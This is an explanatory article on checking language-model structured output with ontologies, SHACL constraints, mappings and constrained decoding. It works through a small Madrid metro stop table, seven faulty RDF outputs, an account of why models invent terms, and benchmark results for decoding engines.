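# Hybrid systems that check language-model output with ontologies, constraints and mappings

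## What is a structured output, and how can it be wrong?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. Most people know these models as chatbots, but companies and research groups also use them to turn documents into data, such as an invoice into a database row, a medical record into a filled-in form, or scientific papers into a searchable catalogue. The output then goes to another program. An error that a human reader would hardly notice, such as a missing quotation mark, can stop that program. In other cases, the program keeps running on wrong data.

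A hybrid system pairs a language model with a symbolic program, which follows explicit rules such as a grammar or a list of permitted terms. The model generates the data, and the program constrains, checks or completes them. Much of the published work on such systems concerns knowledge graphs, which are collections of simple factual statements in a standard format, so terms from that field come up often.

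Structured output is text that a program must be able to read, such as JSON (a notation for labelled fields and nested lists), a table, a set of graph statements or a file of conversion rules. Both its form and its content can be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 21 models. Each model received a passage, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields and their types. The form was usually right, and GPT-5.4, the top model overall, returned JSON that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time. The content was wrong more often. The most accurate model got 83.0% of the individual values exactly right on ordinary text, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7%.

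The scoring is harsh. "United States" scores zero where the answer key has "American", and so do the right values in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so a system with reasoning on might do better. But some of the gap comes from real errors. In one of their examples, a list of occupations contains "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist". A schema validator would not catch this error, because the JSON is valid and the type is correct.

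### Triples, graphs and ontologies

The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is the data format behind most knowledge graphs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, maintains it. RDF data consist of triples, statements of the form subject, property, object: "stop s1, parent station, station st9". (The standard's own word for the property is "predicate".) To keep names unambiguous, RDF uses IRIs, short for Internationalized Resource Identifiers. An IRI looks like a web address but need not lead to a page, and as W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) explains, it names the same thing wherever it occurs. Tomaszuk and Hyland-Wood (2020), in *RDF 1.1*, give the exact definition. A triple is any

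$$(s, p, o) \in (I \cup B) \times I \times (I \cup B \cup L)$$

where $I$ is the set of IRIs, $L$ the set of literals (plain values such as names, numbers and dates) and $B$ the set of blank nodes, which stand for things without a name. Note the middle position, which takes any IRI whatever. RDF has no list of approved properties, so a triple with a made-up property is as good a triple as any other.

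A set of triples forms a graph, with things as the nodes and properties as the arrows between them. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph inclusively, as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary for such a graph. It contains classes (kinds of thing), properties, and axioms about both, and engineers usually write it in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). Three kinds of axiom matter most for checking. A domain axiom states which class a property's subjects belong to, a range axiom states which class its objects belong to, and a disjointness axiom states that two classes have no members in common. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) gives an example. If an ontology states that anything with a birth date is a person and that no city is a person, then a query for a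 city's birth date contradicts the ontology, regardless of the data.

Much of the data people want in a graph starts out in tables. A mapping is a set of rules for turning columns or fields into triples, for instance "for each row, build an IRI from the id column, and attach the value in the name column to it". In *BLINKG*, a benchmark for models that write mappings, Castedo, Iglesias and colleagues (2026) break the work down into choices of class, identifier, property, data type and link to other tables. They report that this phase often takes more than six person-months in large projects, which is a good part of why people would like a model to do it.

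### A table of stops

One scenario in BLINKG uses the Madrid metro's timetable data, where a column links each stop to its parent station. The example here uses a much smaller table, with two names taken from that data.

| id | kind | name | parent station |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | stop | Plaza de Castilla | st9 |
| s2 | stop | Bravo Murillo | st9 |
| st8 | station | | |
| st9 | station | | |

The ontology for this table has two classes and two properties:

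```
ex:Stop          a owl:Class ;
                 owl:disjointWith ex:Station .
ex:Station       a owl:Class .
ex:parentStation a owl:ObjectProperty ;
                 rdfs:domain ex:Stop ;
                 rdfs:range  ex:Station .
ex:name          a owl:DatatypeProperty .
```

Nothing is both a stop and a station, and `ex:parentStation` links a stop to a station. Each stop also has exactly one name and at most one parent station. An engineer could write these last two rules in OWL or in SHACL, W3C's language for rules that selected nodes of a graph must satisfy.

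The notation above is Turtle, the most readable of the ways to write RDF as text, and the correct output for the table looks like this:

```
ex:s1  a ex:Stop ;
       ex:name "Plaza de Castilla" ;
       ex:parentStation ex:st9 .

ex:s2  a ex:Stop ;
       ex:name "Bravo Murillo" ;
       ex:parentStation ex:st9 .

ex:st8 a ex:Station .
ex:st9 a ex:Station .
```

*RDF 1.2 Turtle* (Beckett, Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conventions. A period ends a statement. A semicolon means that the next property belongs to the same subject. A comma, which isn't needed here, means that the next object belongs to the same subject and property. The word `a` abbreviates the property "has type". `ex:s1` is short for a full IRI. A complete file opens with a line that ties the prefix `ex:` to its long form, which the snippets here omit. The file holds eight triples.

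### Seven faulty outputs

Suppose a language model reads the table and the ontology and writes the triples itself. Each output below is the correct file with one thing changed about s1.

| Fault | What the model writes | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ex:s1 ex:name "Plaza de Castilla .` | The closing quotation mark is missing, so the file does not parse | Syntax |
| 2 | `ex:s1 ex:hasParentStation ex:st9 .` | The ontology has no such property | Vocabulary |
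| 3 | `ex:s1 a ex:TransitStop .` | The ontology has no such class | Vocabulary |
| 4 | No `ex:name` triple for s1 | A stop has no name | Rules |
| 5 | `ex:s1 ex:parentStation ex:st8, ex:st9 .` | A stop has two parent stations | Rules |
| 6 | `ex:s1 ex:parentStation ex:s2 .` | The parent, s2, is itself a stop | Rules |
| 7 | `ex:s1 ex:parentStation ex:st8 .` | Well formed, but the table has st9 | Faithfulness |

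The errors are grouped by the least information a checker needs to find them. A checker needs the format's grammar to find a syntax error, a list of the ontology's terms to find a vocabulary error, the axioms and constraints to find a rule error, and the source to find a faithfulness error. The groups do not rank outputs by how false they are. Fault 2 has the right station under the wrong property name, while faults 5 and 6 contain false parents as well as broken rules.

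Syntax errors are the easiest to detect and the most destructive. Turtle does not allow a line break inside a string in ordinary quotation marks, so in fault 1 the parser (the program that turns the text into triples) stops at the end of the line. One missing character can make the whole file unreadable. Al Mustafa and König-Ries (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Knowledge Graph Construction from Semi-Structured Data*, point out that a fatal parsing error may also end validation early, so the reported number of errors can be too low.

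Faults 2 and 3 still parse, because RDF accepts any IRI, and a person would understand them. But a query for every stop whose `ex:parentStation` is st9 returns only s2, with no sign that s1 is missing. Terms like `ex:hasParentStation` are called fabricated terms. A term check catches them by looking up each class and property and rejecting any that are missing from the vocabulary. Models also fabricate identifiers for individual things. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes ontology files that describe digital twins (software counterparts of physical equipment), and lists links to undefined instances among the system's common errors. In the stop table, an example would be a link to an undefined parent station, st10.

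Al Mustafa and König-Ries treat the existence of a term as part of syntactic validity. A separate category for vocabulary errors seems more useful, because a parser cannot find them and because a term check, unlike a parser, can flag correct output when the ontology is incomplete. Orzechowski and colleagues describe a correct query for the population of Dublin that a check flags only because the ontology does not declare `ex:population`, though the data use it. They also cite a crawl of public RDF data in which 14.3% of triples used properties that none of the crawled vocabularies defined.

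In faults 4, 5 and 6, every term exists, but there is a problem in how the triples combine. A gap similar to fault 4, the missing name, occurred in a working system described in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026). The system used a language model to describe machine-learning models for materials science as triples. Its first draft for one of these models, AlchemBERT, contained a pretraining run without a dataset, although the system's constraints required at least one. Such a gap counts as an error only if the graph is assumed to be complete. SHACL constraints make this assumption, while OWL makes the open-world assumption that whatever a graph leaves out is unknown rather than false.

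Fault 7 passes all of these checks. It parses, its terms exist, st8 is a station and s1 has exactly one parent. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as inconsistent when no possible arrangement of the world would make it true. With the ontology added, fault 6 is inconsistent because s2 would have to be both a stop and a station. Fault 7 is consistent because Plaza de Castilla could belong to st8, but according to the table it doesn't. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, uses the term "wrong-valid-schema rate" for the share of outputs that fit their schema but fail a check on the answer. Fault 7 is the same kind of error in a graph.

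Omissions can be just as hard to see. If all three triples about s2 are deleted, the graph still satisfies every rule, because the rules apply to whatever stops are in the graph and don't specify how many there should be. Omissions are common in practice. *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Statistical Tables* (2026) counts the errors a baseline system with a language model made when turning a World Health Organization table into a graph. The system failed on 125 facts: 96 values were missing, 15 were attached to the wrong thing, and the rest lacked an entity or a year. A deterministic parser on the same table lost no values but attached 48 of them to the wrong thing, so errors like fault 7 are not limited to language models.

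How often each kind of error occurs depends partly on how strict the check is. In *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph*, Montenegro, Billami and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large extract relations from 6,370 articles of French law on maintenance. The prompts listed the permitted properties and the classes that each could connect, but no program enforced the list. All the JSON was valid, and at least 99.97% of the classes were in the ontology. Between 82% and 96% of the triples used a property from the ontology, depending on the model and on whether the researchers had merged near-duplicate labels. Only 50% to 73% connected a pair of classes that the ontology permits for that property.

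I would not read that last figure as an error rate, and neither do Montenegro and colleagues. They attribute much of the shortfall to a property being used in reasonable ways that their ontology did not cover. When they inspected the mismatches, they also found true errors, mostly entities assigned the wrong class, such as a legal source typed as an artifact. All four percentages were calculated without comparing the output with the text of the law, so they don't measure faithfulness.

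### Where a check can act

A pipeline can check a model's output during generation, after generation, or in an intermediate representation. During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token (the small piece of text that a model writes at each step) that would break a given grammar or schema. After generation, a parser, a term check, a SHACL validator or an OWL reasoner (a program that derives what follows from an ontology and data, and reports contradictions) can check the finished output. The pipeline can then discard a bad output, pass it to a person, or send the error report back to the model for a corrected version (a repair loop). With an intermediate representation, the model writes something simpler than the final data, a program checks it, and ordinary code turns it into the final form. *Less Is More* (2026) describes such a design for queries in a specialised language, where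 the model only fills in a JSON object with a known schema and deterministic code produces the query. The major providers of language models now offer schema-constrained JSON as a standard feature, so such a design can also include a check during generation with little extra work.

Working systems combine these. Beer and colleagues first ask a model for JSON, with a pointer to the passage that supports each value. A model then converts the JSON to RDF, which a SHACL validator checks. If there are violations, a model receives the report and the original documents and corrects the graph, and this loop repeats until no violations remain. They built a graph of 49 model variants this way, and they note that a clean SHACL report shows that a graph conforms to the constraints, but doesn't guarantee that it is complete or factually correct. An error like fault 7 would not trigger the loop. To look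 for such errors, a person can follow the pointers to the source for a sample of the triples.

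## Why do language models invent terms and break formats?

All seven faults in the stop table can come from the same procedure that produces the correct file. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and a program adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, often choosing with some randomness. After `ex:s1 ex:`, most of the probability likely leads to `parentStation`, especially if the prompt contains the ontology. Some leads to `hasParentStation`, because many published ontologies begin such names with "has", and some to `parent_station`, as a database column might be named. The procedure doesn't check names against a list of valid properties, so the two wrong names are unlikely but still possible.

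### Readable names and opaque codes

A name like `ex:parentStation` describes what it means, so a model can often get a name right in an ontology that never appeared in its training data. Its wrong names look plausible for the same reason. The meaning is predictable, but the ontology's author chose the exact spelling.

A model can also choose a property that exists but has the wrong meaning. *Towards self-configuring Knowledge Graph Construction* (Hofer, Frey and Rahm, 2024) describes an experiment with film data that uses part of the ontology of DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The ontology has two properties for running time, `dbo:runtime` in seconds and `Work/runtime` in minutes. The sample film, *Diamonds*, runs for 91 minutes. If a model attaches the number 91 to `dbo:runtime`, the running time is recorded as 91 seconds, and a check that only tests whether the property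 exists accepts the triple.

Other vocabularies use codes. In Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, the code for Berlin is Q64. In the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for biology, the code for apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death, is GO:0006915. These codes can't be worked out from the names, so unless the prompt supplies a code, a model can reproduce it only if the name and code appeared together often enough in its training data. Otherwise it can still write a Q followed by some digits. Wikidata has more than 100 million items, numbered roughly in sequence, so an invented number will often belong to some other item, and a lookup that only tests whether the number exists will accept it.

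Measured rates of invented terms vary a lot with the task. In the French legal graph, as many as 18% of the triples used a property from outside the ontology. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (2026) tested four newer models on translating rules from ordinary language into SHACL, with the exact ontology terms and a worked example in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no SHACL terms, and the other three (Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5) did so occasionally. Their inventions followed a pattern. To express "if this, then that", SHACL's core language combines `sh:or` and `sh:not`, which is awkward. The models sometimes wrote `sh:if`, `sh:then` or `sh:condition` instead, as a programmer might expect. (An extension of SHACL does use these names, but for other purposes.)

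### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The researchers explain such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that writing valid statements is at least as hard as a simpler job, which is to sort a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, into the two groups. Any language model can do the sorting. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

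$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text.

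The bound follows from the two kinds of sorting mistake, errors above the threshold and valid statements below it. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ of being the model's output but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$. Valid statements below the threshold together get at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability. If they make up more of the training text than that, a calibrated model must still put the matching amount of probability below the threshold, and the rest must go to errors. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

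For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, apart from some small correction terms. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss ontology codes, but these fit the assumptions well because each thing has one correct code, the code is arbitrary, and there are many wrong ones. On this account, a model should do well on a common code such as Q64 and badly on the code of an obscure protein, and better training on the same text would not help much.

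The second part of the explanation concerns later training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than a blank. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is

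$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Structured output can add to this pressure. If a schema requires an identifier and has no option for "unknown", the model has to put something there. Current models also rarely decline when they are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, and the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models did express doubt or offer alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, against 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A program that extracts only plain triples loses these doubts and alternatives, because a plain triple has no room for them.

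### Objections to this account

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both this account and a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system never hallucinates if it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. I don't think the two results conflict, since such a system avoids errors by refusing most questions. The reply is more useful for structured output, because a pipeline can often leave a field empty and pass it to a person.

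Another objection is that benchmarks are only one source of the incentive to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during later training often prefer confident ones, and the automated raters trained on their judgments inherit this preference. If so, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises the expected score under the usual rules and show that these rules are common, but they don't report an experiment in which different scoring made a model guess less. The bound from pretraining is also weak evidence about finished products because, as they point out, later training can change a model's calibration.

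The account is also less relevant when the answer is already in the prompt. If the prompt contains the full ontology and the model still writes `ex:hasParentStation`, missing knowledge can't be the reason. Kalai and colleagues put such cases in a separate category called poor models. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The task is difficult partly because a model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. Long IRIs and accession numbers are also split into chunks, so copying one takes several correct predictions in a row.

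### Rules that span the whole file

Some format rules are local, such as the space between a subject and its property, but others connect distant parts of a file. A bracket opened on line 3 may have to close on line 400, and any prefix used later must be declared at the top. Station st9 must have the same IRI in every row that mentions it, and no two stops may share an IRI, because RDF would treat them as one stop with two names. A parser keeps track of open brackets and declared prefixes as it reads, whereas a language model has to infer them again from the preceding text at each step.

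Small error rates also add up over a long file. Suppose that each triple has a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The eight triples of the stop table are then all correct 99.2% of the time. For a file of 1,000 triples, the probability is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so almost two files in three contain at least one error. For 99% of such files to be free of errors, the model could make only about one mistake in 100,000 triples.

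This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the results of Kelly and colleagues give some idea of how far off that assumption is. They grouped their questions into families of four similar ones and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right about 60% of the time on average, but the actual average was 85.8%. Errors cluster because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. However, failures on different questions in the same family were close to independent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, assuming independence between questions predicted 77.4%, and the actual figure was 80.5%.

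The triples in a file are more like different questions than repeated tries at the same one, so I expect most of the compounding of errors to be real. The exception is a choice that recurs in every row. Once a model has written `ex:hasParentStation` for the first stop, that name is part of the text it continues from, so it will probably use it for the rest. Some files would then have a whole column of errors and others none. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are also not about structured data, the researchers kept only questions some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families of text-only questions, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the same strict measure.

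### What breaks the format in practice

Many format errors are correct syntax from some other language. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) looked at files in TLA+, a language for describing how software systems should behave. Under one of its four prompting methods, 5.9% of the failures came from backticks, which mark code in chat messages. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to write proofs in a small formal language, and most of them sometimes combined expressions in ways that other languages allow but this one doesn't. Only Claude Opus 4.5 made no syntax errors. Model size matters too. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), 87.4% of an 8-billion-parameter model's queries in SPARQL, the query language for RDF, parsed, compared with 93.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

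The most detailed recent test of small models on RDF is *Performance Evaluation of LLMs in Automated RDF Knowledge Graph Generation* (Martin, Cioara and colleagues, 2026). Six open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, had to write a small Turtle record for each of 1,000 log entries from OpenStack, a cloud computing system. Each record included the time, the component, the user and so on. The table shows the percentage of valid records for five of the ten prompt styles tested.

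| Prompt | Qwen | Llama | NuExtract | Gemma | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.6 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.4 | 18.7 |
| One example | 100.0 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 81.9 | 96.0 | 48.1 |
| Examples of every log type | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 94.1 | 63.1 | 42.8 |
| Rules and a silent self-check | 18.1 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Rules and silent scoring of several readings of the log entry | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 |

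With one example, Qwen went from producing almost no valid records to producing only valid ones. Examples let a model copy the pattern of prefixes and punctuation instead of reconstructing it from training. The last two prompts did badly, but this is weak evidence against self-checking in general, because they gave rules instead of worked examples and told the model to check its work without writing anything down. A model without a separate reasoning stage then has nowhere to write a draft, so it must give its first attempt as its answer.

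Most of the invalid records had only small errors, usually missing semicolons, wrong prefixes or malformed IRIs. Llama's self-checked records all failed to parse, but Martin and colleagues could recover triples from every one by searching for text patterns. The perfect scores also need some caution, because log entries follow templates and the longest prompts contained examples of each type, so the models were filling in patterns they had just seen.

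In 2023, even the best commercial models had trouble writing Turtle. Frey, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. The models added explanations or backticks after being told to return only Turtle. When asked for a graph of 80 people, some models wrote only a few and added a comment that 70 or more would follow. Claude 1.3 also left out prefix declarations, which made whole files unparseable.

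Changing the notation doesn't reliably help. *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compared Turtle with JSON-LD, a way to write RDF as JSON, on more than 30 models, mostly on reading and repairing graphs. Neither format was consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did better with JSON-LD on one task and with Turtle on two others.

The newest models make few syntax errors, at least in short outputs. In *NL2SHACL-Bench*, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's SHACL rules parsed after some automatic clean-up, and the other three models produced only a few that did not parse. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 made scattered mistakes with brackets and quotation marks. Claude Opus 4.7's failures all came from a missing declaration for the prefix `rdfs:`, which a line of ordinary code could add.

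## What does constrained decoding guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In constrained decoding, a program called the engine blocks invalid tokens while the model is writing. Fault 1, the missing quotation mark, becomes impossible because the engine blocks the line break until the string is closed.

### How the mask works

The engine starts with a grammar, such as the rules of Turtle, or with a schema written in the standard JSON Schema notation. It compiles this into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads text. A format with nested brackets also needs a stack, a memory that records each bracket when it opens and drops it when it closes. The engine then repeats four steps for every token:

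1. It passes the latest token to the automaton, which updates its state and stack.
2. It finds the set $A(x)$ of allowed tokens, where $x$ is the text so far. A token $v$ is allowed if some continuation $y$ makes $xvy$ a complete, valid output.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero. This is the mask.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and samples the next token from them.

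The new probability of an allowed token is therefore

$$p'(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A(x)} p(u \mid x)}$$

In JSON, only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow an opening brace, so the decoding engine blocks everything else (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*).

Suppose a model has written `ex:s1` and must choose a property, and the mask allows only the two properties in the ontology. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each name is one token.

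| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `ex:hasParentStation` | 0.55 | 0 |
| `ex:parentStation` | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| `ex:name` | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.13 | 0 |

Without the mask, the fabricated term was the most likely choice. The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.32, so the mask raises the correct property's probability from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94.

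Real models write such names in several tokens, and the mask filters only the next token. If the ontology also contained `ex:hasPlatform`, the token `has`, with a probability of 0.55, would be legal, and after rescaling the model would choose it 63% of the time. Only `Platform` could follow, so the model would then write the wrong property even if it gave `Platform` just a 2% chance. In that case, rescaling the probabilities of whole names would give `ex:hasPlatform` about 3% and `ex:parentStation` about 91%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, note that exact sampling of this kind is intractable for full outputs, so researchers rely on approximations.

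### What engines enforce in practice

The guarantee depends on how well the engine translates the schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real JSON schemas, tested six engines on most of them, and defined three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its outputs in the experiment also comply with the schema. It has true coverage if it allows every valid output and blocks every invalid one. No experiment can establish true coverage, because the number of possible outputs is infinite.

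The table shows the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted (declared coverage) and complied with (empirical coverage), for simple function calls and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls, accepted | Function calls, complied | Large schemas, accepted | Large schemas, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
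| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |

OpenAI's row is not directly comparable with the others, which use a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI also took a different approach, rejecting most of the large schemas but complying with all those it accepted. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 seconds to generate, and features such as `minItems`, `maxItems` and `enum` (a list of permitted values) often took Outlines between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

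An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, XGrammar had compile errors in 3 categories and let invalid output through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let invalid output through in 1. The user sees a compile error, but catching invalid output from a permissive engine still requires running an ordinary validator on the finished file.

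These figures are from early 2025, and the engines have changed since, but translation problems persist. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) could not convert 5 of the 100 schemas in one test set, and enforced only general JSON syntax for those. Constrained output can also fail to parse, for example when it reaches a length limit while a bracket is still open. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, constrained decoding raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%.

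Speed is now a smaller problem. A simple engine has to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Li and colleagues precompute which stack states would accept each token and combine the results into a single classifier. The engine then reads the stack once to get the whole mask of allowed tokens. For JSON schemas with Llama 3, this took 2.3 microseconds per token, compared with 73 for the fastest earlier engine and about 26,000 for XGrammar. Preparation takes around half a minute to a minute per schema.

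Sun and colleagues speed up a different kind of parser by discarding records that can no longer affect the result. Their engine, Formatron, built masks much faster than XGrammar in most tests, but the difference nearly disappeared when they included the model's running time. Gemma 2 9B produced 18.16 JSON objects per second without constraints, 18.02 with Formatron and 17.72 with XGrammar.

### Which of the seven faults disappear

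A Turtle grammar removes fault 1. To remove faults 2 and 3, the engineer replaces the grammar's general rule for IRIs with lists of allowed terms, so that only `ex:name` and `ex:parentStation` can appear in the property position and only `ex:Stop` and `ex:Station` can follow `a`. The model then cannot write `ex:hasParentStation` or `ex:TransitStop`.

Faults 4, 5 and 6 are harder because they depend on the rest of the file. An automaton needs a separate state for each number it counts, so a rule such as "between 2 and 400 items" multiplies its size. In Turtle, the triples about a stop may appear anywhere in the file and in any order. To enforce "every stop has a name", the automaton therefore needs a separate state for each possible set of stops that already have one. With $n$ stops there are $2^n$ such sets, which is more than a billion for 30 stops.

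To detect Fault 6, where the parent is itself a stop, the engine has to compare the identifier after `ex:parentStation` with identifiers elsewhere in the file, possibly ones that the model has not yet written. Most engines support context-free grammars, which can pair brackets but cannot check in general that two arbitrary names in distant places are the same. Li and colleagues' method handles only deterministic context-free grammars, a narrower class.

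An engineer can avoid some of these faults by changing the output format. If the model writes one JSON object per stop, with a required name and a single value for the parent, the schema rules out faults 4 and 5. If a program first reads the station identifiers from the table and lists them as the only permitted parents, the schema also rules out fault 6. Fault 7 can still occur, because st8 is on the list. A required field guarantees only that the model writes something there. In one test, Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer competition maths problems in XML, and its accuracy fell by 59 points. The model had filled the answer field with phrases about how to solve the problem.

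### Effects on accuracy

On short extraction tasks with small models, constraints usually help. Li and colleagues used JSON-Mode-Eval, a set of instructions that each come with a schema and a correct answer, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the answer exactly. The table gives the percentage correct on the first attempt.

| Model | No constraint | JSON syntax only | Full schema |
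|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 28.3 | 29.3 | 56.6 |

Enforcing syntax alone barely helped. The gains came from enforcing the schema, which also fixes the field names and types. The results were similar on Spider, a benchmark of database questions, where the engine enforced only the syntax of SQL, the standard database query language. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 23.1% to 24.9% for Llama, from 21.1% to 21.2% for Qwen and from 0.4% to 1.4% for Gemma. A general SQL grammar does not contain the column names of a particular database, so a model can still invent one.

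Sun and colleagues found larger gains where the unconstrained model did badly. With a schema enforced by Formatron, accuracy rose from 9% to 52% for Mistral 7B and from 47% to 67% for Llama 3 8B, and stayed at 73% for Gemma 2 9B. The choice of engine also mattered, as Gemma reached 80% with Outlines. One reason they give is that JSON Schema does not specify where spaces and line breaks may go, so engines make different choices, and models are sensitive to them.

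### How a constraint can hide an error

The mask worked well in the earlier example because the ontology had a property with the right meaning. Suppose the table gains a column for the year each stop opened, and the ontology has no property for it. The model gives `ex:openingYear` a probability of 0.95, `ex:name` 0.02 and `ex:parentStation` 0.01. The mask removes `ex:openingYear`, which raises `ex:name` to 0.67, so the file probably states that Plaza de Castilla is also named "1961".

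Without the constraint, a term check after generation would have flagged `ex:openingYear`, and an engineer would have learned that the ontology lacked a property. With the constraint, every term exists, so the check has nothing to flag. A rule allowing only one name per stop would happen to catch the error in this example, but nothing would catch the error if the property were less restricted.

*The Constraint Tax* measured this effect in models with under 2 billion parameters, on simple puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid, meaning that they fitted the schema. When the engine enforced the schema, all outputs were valid, but the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, while the share that were valid and correct hardly changed (12.0% and 11.0%). In effect, the constraint turned outputs that a parser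 would have rejected into wrong answers that the parser would accept.

A constraint can also introduce errors. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output always fitted the schema, even without enforcement, but enforcement reduced its accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The study does not explain why enforcement affected durations. Another small model in the study, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement.

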